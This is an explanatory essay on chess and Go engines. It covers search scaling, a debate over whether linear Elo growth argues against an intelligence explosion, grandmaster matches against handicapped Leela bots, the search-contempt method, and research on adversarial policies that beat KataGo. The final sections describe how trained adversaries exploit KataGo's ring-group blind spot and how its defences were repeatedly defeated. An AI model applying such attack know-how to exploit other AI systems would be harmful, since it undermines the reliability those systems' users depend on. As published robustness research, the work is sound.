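Training compute, however, differs from thinking time. It improves the network before any game starts, while the chess experiments leave the engine's knowledge unchanged. Jones's other test allows a fair comparison because it took finished networks and varied their search from one node to 512. Ratings rose with more search and then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to one of these series and predicted the gains from larger searches quite accurately from smaller ones.

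So the gains from search can fall even where draws are impossible. But these boards were small, and the best networks already played perfectly on them, so more search could not help. The results suggest that gains shrink in any game as a player nears perfect play, and that draws make the decline in chess much steeper. Jones also found that search and training can replace each other. A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

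Go would be a better test, since it is far from solved and draws are rare, but the evidence is thinner than for chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which ratings of past Go and chess programs rose steadily as computing power multiplied. Those programs also differed in their software, so the study can't isolate the effect of search. Blass asked whether top Go engines still gain more than chess engines from a doubling of search time, and the replies contained arguments but no measurements.

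### Does linear Elo mean limited machine improvement?

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power doubled about every 18 months and algorithms improved at a similar pace. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponential improvements in the designer produce only linear improvements in the designs.

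Felten put this into a formula. If a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log(I), then after time T it has grown to about T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten admitted that nobody can be sure machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible and thought that believers in an intelligence explosion had the burden of proof.

The straight line is well supported. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating on a Swedish list rose very regularly, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress. But the line reflects gains from both computing power and software. As the tests above show, a given engine gains less from each successive doubling, and programmers made up for this by improving the software. At the same time control, Stockfish 15 was 555 to 661 points stronger than Stockfish 7, depending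 on the openings.

The more serious problem is that Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Fogelson and colleagues compare it with an older measure, Bradley–Terry strength, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. A steady gain of 70 Elo points per doubling of compute therefore multiplies strength by about 1.5 each time, and a straight-line rise in Elo over time is exponential growth in strength.

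Some of Felten's readers made the same objection, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He defined a second rating, "ExpElo", by exponentiating Elo, and agreed that the two ratings make identical predictions about every game. We can convert any measure that grows linearly into one that grows exponentially, and vice versa. Felten concluded that we have to ask which measure best matches what people mean by intelligence. In the next post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he called measuring intelligence with numbers "fraught with complexity".

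That concession seriously weakens the original argument, because the formula depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that the speed of machine design is proportional to Bradley–Terry strength instead of Elo. At 70 points per doubling, strength grows as compute to the power 0.58. If we replace compute with intelligence, I, in this relation, I would grow roughly as T^2.4, much faster than Felten's near-straight line. At the 150 points per doubling that Jones measured for training in Hex, the power is 1.25, and the same formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. These results, which are not forecasts, show that similar game data can give either slow growth or an explosion, depending on what one chooses to plot.

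The reply also has limits, because multiplying an engine's odds of winning matters only if it does not already win almost every game. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so further gains in strength hardly change the result against a human on equal terms. They could still matter when the engine gives a handicap. The task determines whether one should care about a bounded quantity, such as the share of games won, or an unbounded one, such as strength.

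Felten may still be right that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for one rests on growth assumptions its defenders haven't adequately supported. Chess ratings don't support either side, because they measure how well programs play chess, and the dispute is about how much faster a better designer could build its successor.

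## Chess matches in which the engine starts with less material

In the previous section's tests, engines played each other with full sets of pieces. Finding out how much missing material skill can make up for requires matches between strong humans and an engine that starts without some of its pieces. Grandmasters have played such matches since at least 2007, at first against the engines Rybka and Komodo, and since 2024 mostly against bots (programs that play automatically on a server) built from Leela.

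The time control matters a great deal in these matches. A control of 15'+10" gives each player 15 minutes for the game plus ten seconds per move. Bullet games give each player a minute or two, blitz games around 3'+2", rapid games 10 to 15 minutes, and classical games an hour or more.

The table lists the main matches, with the human's score first.

| Date | Human (FIDE rating, where known) | Engine | Handicap | Time control | Score |
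|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | knight | 15'+10" | 5–1 |
| July 2021 | Anthony Wirig | Komodo Dragon | knight | 15'+10" | 6–3 |
| January 2022 | Eugene Perelshteyn | Komodo Dragon | knight | 15'+10" | 4–2 |
| January 2022 | Ben Finegold | Komodo Dragon | knight | 15'+10" | 4–2 |
| March 2024 | David Navara (2669) | Leela | knight | blitz | 7–3 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela | knight | 15'+10" | 3–15 |
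| December 2024 | Awonder Liang (2687) | Leela | knight | 3'+2" | 2–8 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang (2687) | Leela | knight | 8'+3" and 10'+5" | 2.5–1.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | Leela | knight | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Leela | knight | 3'+2" | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela | knight | 3'+2" | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela | rook | 3'+2" | 4.5–9.5 |
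| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest (2532) | Leela | queen | 3'+0" | 1–3 |
| November 2025 | 17 players (average 2166) | Leela | rook | 90'+30" | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Leela | queen for knight | 3'+1" | 20–14 |

### Grandmasters against Komodo

Engines could already beat grandmasters at smaller handicaps. Benjamin played odds matches against Rybka in 2007 and 2008 and against Komodo in 2017, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Kaufman (2020) recalled in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"* that Lenderman lost a rapid match 2–1 around 2018 to Komodo, which started each game two pawns down. Komodo also beat the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave 4–2 in games with varied handicaps.

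In 2020 the engine Komodo lost a rapid match 5-1 to the grandmaster Smerdon after starting each game without one of its knights. Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, calls it the first match on record in which a grandmaster received knight odds in rapid chess from any opponent. About three quarters of the predictions made beforehand, including those of many grandmasters, favored Komodo. Smerdon, who is semi-retired and works as an economist, blundered in the opening of the first game and lost it. He then won five in a row by trading pieces at the right moments and winning the endgames with his extra piece, which in one case took more than a hundred moves. Kaufman, of the Komodo team, concluded that at that speed a full knight was "just too much" to give a grandmaster.

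The next three matches supported him. Naphthalin's *Leela vs GM David Navara* gives their scores. Across those matches and Smerdon's, the engine scored 8 points out of 27, the result expected of a player about 150 Elo points weaker than the grandmasters it faced.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal, whose rating was much lower, at about 1100, tried the same thing against Stockfish 14. The engine played on Lichess's strongest setting, which allowed it one second per move.

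With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering the extra queen. With Stockfish missing both bishops, titotal won two of four games and estimated a win rate of about 50%. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more to get a win, for a win rate of about 2%. With Stockfish missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

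titotal also estimated how highly rated a player would have to be to do as well against Stockfish with all its pieces. The answers were about 3900 for the queen-odds result, 3549 for two bishops and 2750 for the rook. By the Elo formula a 2% score corresponds to about 2870, so the last figure looks a little low. The small number of games matters more. Nine wins in ten are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and two wins in four are consistent with nearly anything.

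The large gap between the two-bishop and rook handicaps is more convincing. It's surprising by the values that beginners learn, which count a bishop as three pawns and a rook as five, so that two bishops are worth only one pawn more than a rook. But a rook starts in the corner and often does little until the endgame. In the opening, titotal was effectively playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

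In one of these games, titotal was still a pawn up, with a rook against a knight. titotal saw that the knight was threatening to attack the king and rook at once, and moved the rook away. Stockfish then gave check with the knight, which drove the king to a square where a bishop could attack both pieces. Only one rook move would have kept titotal's advantage.

titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at these odds, by choosing traps and positions that the opponent would find difficult. The developers of the Leela odds bots got an engine to do something similar.

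### The Leela odds bots

The bot that played Navara in March 2024 was ordinary Leela with a high contempt setting, which makes an engine assume its opponent is weaker. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, says the match came about because of that feature. Navara, then ranked 65th in the world, won comfortably, even in the six games played with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, where he scored 4.5 points.

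Later that year the developers switched to a network trained on knight-odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that it beat Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, two draws and two losses, a score of 83%. They played with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move, the time control at which four grandmasters had beaten Komodo. Kaufman later gave a total of 19 wins, three draws and two losses over 24 games, but cautioned that Lenderman had started playing too fast after the first ten. Haste alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Leela's 83% and Komodo's 30%.

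*Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024) billed Liang, who was ranked 42nd in the world, as the highest-rated player ever to take knight odds from an engine in a recorded match. Navara, whose rating was almost the same, had scored 75% against the bot at 3'+2" nine months earlier. Liang scored 20% at the same time control, which shows how much the bot had improved.

Benjamin, IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, then played the first knight-odds exhibition match at a classical time control. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account of the match. Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five, and Leela saved the last game from a losing endgame. Leela scored 50% without its king's knight and did worse without its queen's knight.

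The day after the match ended, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games against the bot and drew only one. Nakamura did slightly better in May. He planned to play three games, won the first and lost the next two, then kept playing in the hope of a second win but didn't get one. The Spectator reported that he lost 14–2. Leela started all his games without its king's knight, the handicap that seems to suit it better. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, noted that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

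A few weeks later, Nakamura played Leela's rook-odds bot. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference, but he won only two games, drew five and lost seven. His score rose from 12.5% at knight odds to 32%, equivalent to a gain of about 210 Elo points. The comparison isn't exact, because Nakamura had the first move in eight of the rook-odds games and Leela was running on a faster graphics card.

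Nakamura had also drawn a bullet match against Leela at queen odds. Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, lost 3–1 to the queen-odds bot in games with three minutes per player and no increment. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report of that match. Ehlvest thought he had lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to.

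### Rook odds at classical speed in Jerusalem

Nearly all of these defeats were in fast games, so they did not show whether a good player with time to think could still lose with an extra rook. On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to test this in games with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Blass organised the event and partly paid for it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the results in detail.

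The players sat at real boards and entered their moves online only when they were ready. They earned prize money for wins and draws, and the venue ruled out cheating. Leela had much less time than the players, running at blitz speed on a single graphics card in Kaufman's home, with up to 12 games at once.

Seventeen of the players faced Leela in a total of 31 rook-odds games. These players had FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463 and included two international masters, three FIDE masters (the title below international master) and four national masters. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, this gave Leela a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 rating that FIDE requires for the FIDE master title.

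The estimate is based on only 31 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The estimate may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

Leela did better against the nine titled players, with a performance rating of 2417 over 17 games, though with so few games the difference could easily be chance. The organisers attribute it to the bot's setup. The bot is configured for an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it will repeat moves for a draw when the opening goes badly. They say weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. But the untitled players in Jerusalem drew three of 14 games and the titled ones five of 17, so the weaker players did not draw more often.

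Kaufman was struck by how well a human had to play to win. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score of up to 100%, based on how much their moves reduced Stockfish's estimate of their winning chances. No human won with less than 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. A player who starts in a winning position and keeps it will get a high score almost automatically, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The losses are more informative, since they show that a few mistakes were enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook.

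Leela also played a few games at other odds during the event. It won both its games at knight odds, one against the top-rated international master. With both knights missing, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743. One draw was due to a computer crash, and three of the five games were against underrated 12- and 13-year-olds, so Kaufman thought the rating at which Leela would break even against adults was closer to 2000.

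Kaufman concluded that the usual piece values are wrong for the start of the game. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, he values a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. This fits titotal's results against Stockfish, which were far better when the engine was missing two bishops, worth about 7 on this scale, than when it was missing a rook.

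### The 2026 challenges

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that started without its queen, while the player started without a knight. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had to play all 30 games within 16 hours. Each side initially had three minutes per game, with no time added per move. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players under these conditions, so Kaufman added one second per move.

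Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it took several days for anyone to win the challenge. Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, had a losing score on his first day but finished ahead, 20–14. The next best score was 25–32, by the international master Felix Xie. Several other grandmasters failed. With three minutes per player plus one second per move, the bot's performance rating was about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale, and it was over 100 points higher without the extra second.

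This bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds. When the team first put a queen-for-knight bot on Lichess, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its rapid strength at a Lichess rating of about 2250. In 2026 Kaufman put its blitz strength there at about 2800. The faster games account for some of that rise, but probably not most of it.

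A second challenge, played at three minutes with no increment and with both of Leela's knights missing, began on 21 March 2026. To win it, a player must outscore Leela and win at least ten games. Kaufman expected this to again take a player of about 2700 strength. He doesn't appear to have announced a winner.

### How the games are won and lost

The human's best plan is to trade pieces. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material, on the usual values, against the engine's 30, a 30% advantage. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. This is how titotal beat Stockfish and Smerdon beat Komodo. The five human wins in Jerusalem also came from simplifying into winning endgames.

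The Leela bots therefore avoid trades. Kaufman argued that this is right against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The bots also look for closed positions, where locked pawns make it hard for the human to use the extra material without giving some back. In the queen-for-knight challenge, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, and they often failed to win endgames when they were still a piece up.

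In January 2025 a FIDE master with a Lichess bullet rating of 3001 made mistakes in a short game against the queen-odds bot, with one minute for each player. Restrepo posted the moves in the thread on the Benjamin match.

In the first 17 moves, Leela, playing White, traded only two pairs of pawns, and the two sides castled on opposite sides of the board. Leela then gave up a pawn to open lines towards the black king. Black's knight took the pawn and jumped deep into White's position, where it attacked a rook. Leela moved the rook aside and then moved a bishop out of its way, so that the rook attacked the knight. Black used those two moves to line up rooks for an attack on White's king, and Leela took the knight.

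Black was still far ahead, but Black's next rook move let a white knight attack the rook and the queen at once. Black saved the queen and lost the rook for the knight. That left Black with a queen against a rook, plus an extra pawn, which would normally be enough to win.

Leela next pushed a pawn to attack one of Black's bishops, and Black captured the pawn. This opened a diagonal to Black's king, and Leela put a bishop on it. The black pawn guarding the attacked bishop was now pinned, so it couldn't move without exposing the king. Black overlooked this, and a white rook took the bishop without White losing anything in return. The rook now also pinned the neighboring pawn, which was guarding Black's other bishop, and Leela's second rook took that bishop on the next move. In four moves, Black had gone from a clearly winning material lead to rough equality on the usual count, and White's pieces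 were all around the black king. Black resigned three moves later, with the last knight under attack and undefended.

Every step in this game was a tactic that a master would normally see. Kaufman says losses at full queen odds usually involve at least one fairly obvious blunder. At rook or knight odds, the human more often loses through a series of small mistakes, or makes a single error that leaves the position close and is then outplayed. Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from deep complications. Masters can usually work these out given enough time, but sooner or later Leela's opponents overlooked something.

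Avoiding a loss to an engine that starts with less material is much easier than beating it, and the engine wins mainly because its opponents try to win. Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2080, drew three rook-odds games in a row in July 2025. He locked the pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares, without trying to attack, and the bot could not break through. One game lasted 125 moves. Players in the 2026 queen-for-knight challenge also found it fairly easy to draw, because the bot usually repeated moves when it was far behind.

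### The effect of thinking time

A slower time control helps only the human, because the Leela bots examine a fixed number of positions per move. The limit was 20,000 at the start of the match against Benjamin, and the bot moved in about a second. The team raised the limit to 30,000 after the first day, which increased the time per move to about a second and a half. Benjamin scored 2.5 out of 3 before the change and 2 out of 5 after it, though Kaufman admitted that the drop might be a coincidence. The developers keep the limit low because more search makes the bot play more like a normal engine.

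Liang scored 20% at 3'+2" and 62.5% at the slower speeds, a difference of about 330 Elo points, although he played only four slower games. Kaufman guessed that knight odds would be balanced for Nakamura at around 10'+5".

Kaufman tried to measure how much better the bot performed at rook odds in blitz than in classical chess. In blitz, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, it had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50 with an average rating of 2714, which gave it a performance rating of 2909. In the classical games in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2321, about 600 points lower. Kaufman put the usual difference in quality of play between these speeds at about 500 points, and suggested that odds make it larger.

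The evidence for that last step is weak, because the blitz opponents were nearly 550 points stronger than the players in Jerusalem. If the bot performs better against stronger players, as Kaufman believes, part of the 600-point gap comes from the opponents, not the clock. When only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the gap is 492 points, almost exactly the usual difference. Both gaps are very large. With the same handicap, the same bot beats nearly everyone in the world at 3'+2" but is about as strong as a FIDE master at 90'+30".

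Kaufman estimates that a human needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even with the engine in classical chess at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. He would add 100 points for a time control of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and another 100 for Fischer Random chess.

The rook figure is somewhat above the overall result in Jerusalem and close to the result against titled players. The knight figure is supported by less evidence. Against Benjamin the bot had a performance rating of about 2430, with a margin of error of roughly 150 points either way, and the bot had improved by the end of the year. Kaufman wrote that the knight-odds win over the international master in Jerusalem confirmed his estimate, but one game is not enough to confirm it.

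### Weaknesses of the match evidence

Most of the matches had fewer than 20 games, and the bots kept changing between matches. The players also chose to take part, and some practised. Xiong said his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the challenge. A grandmaster playing an odds bot for the first time may therefore do worse than after a few weeks of practice.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that bullet and blitz games prove nothing because humans make too many oversights at those speeds, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players are reluctant to play long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He suggested that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" is roughly equal to a 2200 player at 30'+10". Blitz scores do overstate what the bots can do against a careful opponent,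 as Whittington argued, but Leela also won most of its games in Jerusalem, which were slower than the ones he asked for.

Prizes affect how people play. In Jerusalem a draw earned money, so a player who was a rook up but running into trouble had a reason to settle for a draw. In the queen-for-knight challenge a draw hardly helped, so players had to take risks to win, and some lost games they could have drawn. The two events therefore measure slightly different things, even after allowing for their different handicaps and time controls.

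Most of the reports also come from people who work on the bots. Kaufman supplies the computers, chooses the networks, tunes the settings and updates the opening moves. He also set the rules of the 2026 challenges, changed the time control partway through the first one, and calculated many of the ratings quoted above. The games are public on Lichess, however, so others can check his claims, and sometimes do. He wrote in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that nobody had yet managed even a level score against the knight-odds bot. Blass looked up the games and found that one anonymous grandmaster had scored 4.5–4.5 at 15'+5".

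## How programs exploit a particular opponent's mistakes

Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to an amateur rated about 1100 when it started without its queen. Leela's queen-odds bot has the same handicap, but by April 2025 it was breaking even against players rated about 2770 on Lichess in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Leela's developers achieved this by changing what the program assumes about its opponent and which games it learns from.

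### Why ordinary engines play handicap games badly

An ordinary chess engine calculates as if its opponent will reply perfectly. If it starts without a rook, every move loses against perfect replies, so it scores them all as about equally bad and chooses between them on small differences that may not matter against a human.

Suppose such an engine could play a quiet move and score 5% on average against a particular human. It could instead set a trap that has only one good answer. The engine loses if the human finds the answer, and the game becomes level if the human misses it. If the human misses it 40% of the time, the engine's average score from the trap is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. But the engine evaluates the trap as if the human will find the answer, so it plays the quiet move if the trap's evaluation is even slightly lower.

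Ordinary engines also trade pieces too readily, even though trades help the human, because an even trade may hardly change their evaluation.

Another problem is that handicap positions are unfamiliar to modern engines, because their networks learn mostly from games that began with full sets of pieces. A strong program almost never loses its queen in the first few moves, so the networks have trained on few positions where the queen is missing and every other piece is still on its starting square.

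### Contempt

The developers' first remedy was contempt, the setting that makes an engine assume its opponent is weaker. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss in each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a version of contempt that adjusts these chances for the two players' ratings. Most engines' contempt works differently, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024).

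In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Sadler compares the contempt setting to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings that give the best winning chances. Leela suggests sharper play as the rating gap grows.

Leela Chess Zero's first knight-odds bot, described in *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, searched as if a player rated 3300 faced one rated 2800. After almost three months and more than 1,800 games, the project estimated the bot's strength at about 2630 in rapid and 2700 in blitz on FIDE's scale. In about 180 bullet games against strong players, the bot won 178 and drew two. It used an ordinary Leela network with no special training for starting without a knight.

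Contempt worked less well at larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. The best contempt setting hardly changed with the size of the handicap, which suggested to the developers that contempt mainly helped by producing reasonable openings and avoiding forced trades.

Contempt also needs a fairly long search, because it changes how Leela evaluates positions but not the network's initial estimate of which moves are worth examining. The developers recommended searching at least 10,000 nodes so that the new evaluations could override those estimates.

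### Networks trained on handicap games

In 2024 the developers began retraining Leela's networks on handicap games. According to Marcogio9, they produced the first of these games by having Leela play with contempt and without a knight against an engine that imitated strong humans.

Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the later games, explained the method in Kaufman's thread, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network plays every game a piece down against a human-like network that has all its pieces, and the two never swap colours. The retrained network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how humans play with the other, so its search can look for moves that humans are likely to miss.

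One of the human-like networks was Maia, which learned from games on Lichess instead of self-play. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact move a human will play up to 53% of the time. Versions of Leela match the human move about 43% of the time, and versions of Stockfish about 38%.

The developers started from strong existing networks, so 100,000 to 500,000 games were enough to train the handicap networks. Kaufman thinks training from scratch would take millions of games, though it might give even stronger networks. He says the handicap networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. They also needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves.

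In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project compared two bots that play at a handicap. One gives up a queen for a knight and uses the network made for rook odds. The other gives up two knights and has its own network. Kaufman considers two knights a slightly larger handicap, yet the two-knight bot had done almost as well against humans, which he attributes to its network.

This training makes the networks unsuitable for other purposes. The developer notune warns in *LeelaQueenOdds* that the queen-odds network rates its starting position as completely equal. That rating may be a fair forecast of results against the version of Maia used in training, but it is badly wrong about the position's value under perfect play.

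The queen-odds network also trained only as White. In April 2025, Kaufman reported in Restrepo's thread that, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, the bot broke even against players rated 2767 on Lichess when it had White and 2607 when it had Black. Moving first is worth about 100 points in odds games by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, so the one-sided training may explain only about 60 points of this 160-point difference.

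### Search-contempt

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search. On each visit, the program follows a line of moves from the current position to a new one, evaluates the new position with its network, and updates the average value of each move along the way. Later visits favour moves with high averages for whichever side is to play, so the longer the program searches, the more its averages reflect the opponent's best replies.

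Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how the program simulates the opponent. Wherever the opponent is to move, the search runs normally until it has made a fixed number of visits, N. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. On later visits it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however well or badly they turn out:

probability of a reply = visits to that reply at the freeze / N

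The program goes on searching its own moves in the usual way. If N is infinite, the method is the same as ordinary search.

In April 2025 the queen-odds bot used N = 40, which Kaufman described as the estimated level of a fair opponent at those odds. Suppose the bot can set a trap that the opponent's natural reply falls into and a less obvious reply refutes. If 30 of the first 40 visits go to the natural reply and 10 to the refutation, the search evaluates the trap from then on as if the opponent will fall into it three times out of four. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits towards the refutation and eventually reject the trap.

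Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search gets worse between 800 and 20,000 nodes because the extra nodes strengthen both sides of the simulated game. At first the program gains by correcting its own oversights. Then the simulated opponent finds refutations that the real one would miss, so the program stops setting traps and plays like a normal engine. With search-contempt, the extra nodes improve the program's play while the simulated opponent stays weak.

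Joshi says that ordinary search works best at about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. This order makes sense because a program playing without its queen needs bigger mistakes from its opponent, so it has to assume the opponent is weaker.

If we treat the percentages as scores, the best result with search-contempt is about 370 Elo points above the best with ordinary search. Joshi puts the gain at only about 150 points against humans online. The paper does not name the test opponent or give the number of games. If the opponent was a program that imitates humans, it may have been more likely than real people to make the kinds of mistakes that the search assumes.

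A program that assumes its opponent is weak also sometimes plays a bad move because it expects a bad reply. One user complained that the queen-odds bot occasionally made one-move blunders, and Kaufman thought the 40-visit limit was the likely cause.

In one of Joshi's examples, the program played itself at normal chess with N = 5. The position was level, and a quiet rook move would have kept it level. Search-contempt pushed a pawn instead, because the network at first rated the resulting position as about equal. A deeper search rated it at −0.82, where −1 is a certain loss.

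By December 2025 the developers had split the search to reduce such blunders. Some visits now follow ordinary search and the rest use the frozen replies, with the share using frozen replies growing as the search goes on. McGowan wrote that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. The team hoped to improve this.

### Which cause matters more

People disagree about whether ordinary engines are weak at odds mainly because they assume perfect replies or because the positions are unfamiliar.

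With an ordinary network and a changed contempt setting, Leela became competitive with grandmasters at knight odds in fast games, which suggests that the assumption matters a great deal. Joshi's table also supports this. The queen-odds bots had networks trained on queen-odds positions, yet ordinary search still played worse once it looked too far ahead. The network's unfamiliarity with the positions can't easily explain that, since the network stays the same as the search gets longer.

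The best evidence that unfamiliar positions weaken Leela's play is its trouble with missing bishops. In 2023 the developers found that Leela with contempt played reasonably even without a rook and a knight, but poorly without bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the pawns left weak by their absence. On the developers' scale, a rook and a knight are worth 7.6 points and a pair of bishops only 7. If Leela's only problem were that it assumed perfect replies, it should have played worse without the rook and knight than without the bishops.

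Stockfish's network may have had similar trouble when Stockfish played titotal without its bishops, which would help explain why it was so much easier to beat that way than without a rook. But nearly all the evidence about causes comes from Leela, whose network and search differ from Stockfish's.

The unfamiliarity explanation can still be right even though engines examine huge numbers of positions with a missing queen during normal games, if only to reject the moves that lose it. An engine can reject such a move just by evaluating the resulting position as bad. To play on from there, it has to pick whichever of many losing moves gives a human the most trouble, and normal games hardly train that skill.

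The handicap networks learned from games with missing pieces against opponents that made human mistakes. Both conditions clearly matter, but because the training changed them together, we can't say how much of the gain came from each. A clearer test would train one network on handicap games against a full-strength engine and another on the same handicap against a human-like engine, then play both against people. The developers were trying to build a stronger bot, and their accounts describe no such test.

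### A blind spot in Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. The stronger player can give a handicap by letting the weaker one place several stones before the game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a setting for such games called playout doubling advantage. It works somewhat like contempt, making KataGo play as if it could search more than its opponent.

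In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exploited KataGo's own mistakes by training programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones with more search. It simulated KataGo's replies using KataGo's network instead of its own. McGowan has suggested adapting this search method for the chess bots, so that the human-like network would search for its own replies without access to everything the bot had found.

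The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

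This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, so more search helped KataGo but did not remove the blind spot. The adversary itself did best with 128 to 600 visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It also won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which shows how closely it had adapted to KataGo.

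A human can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same kind of attack to beat several other top Go programs.

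### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo made only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games with KataGo making 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring attack.

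In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own repair, which had continued in the meantime. One new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and a newer ring attack to the training games. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

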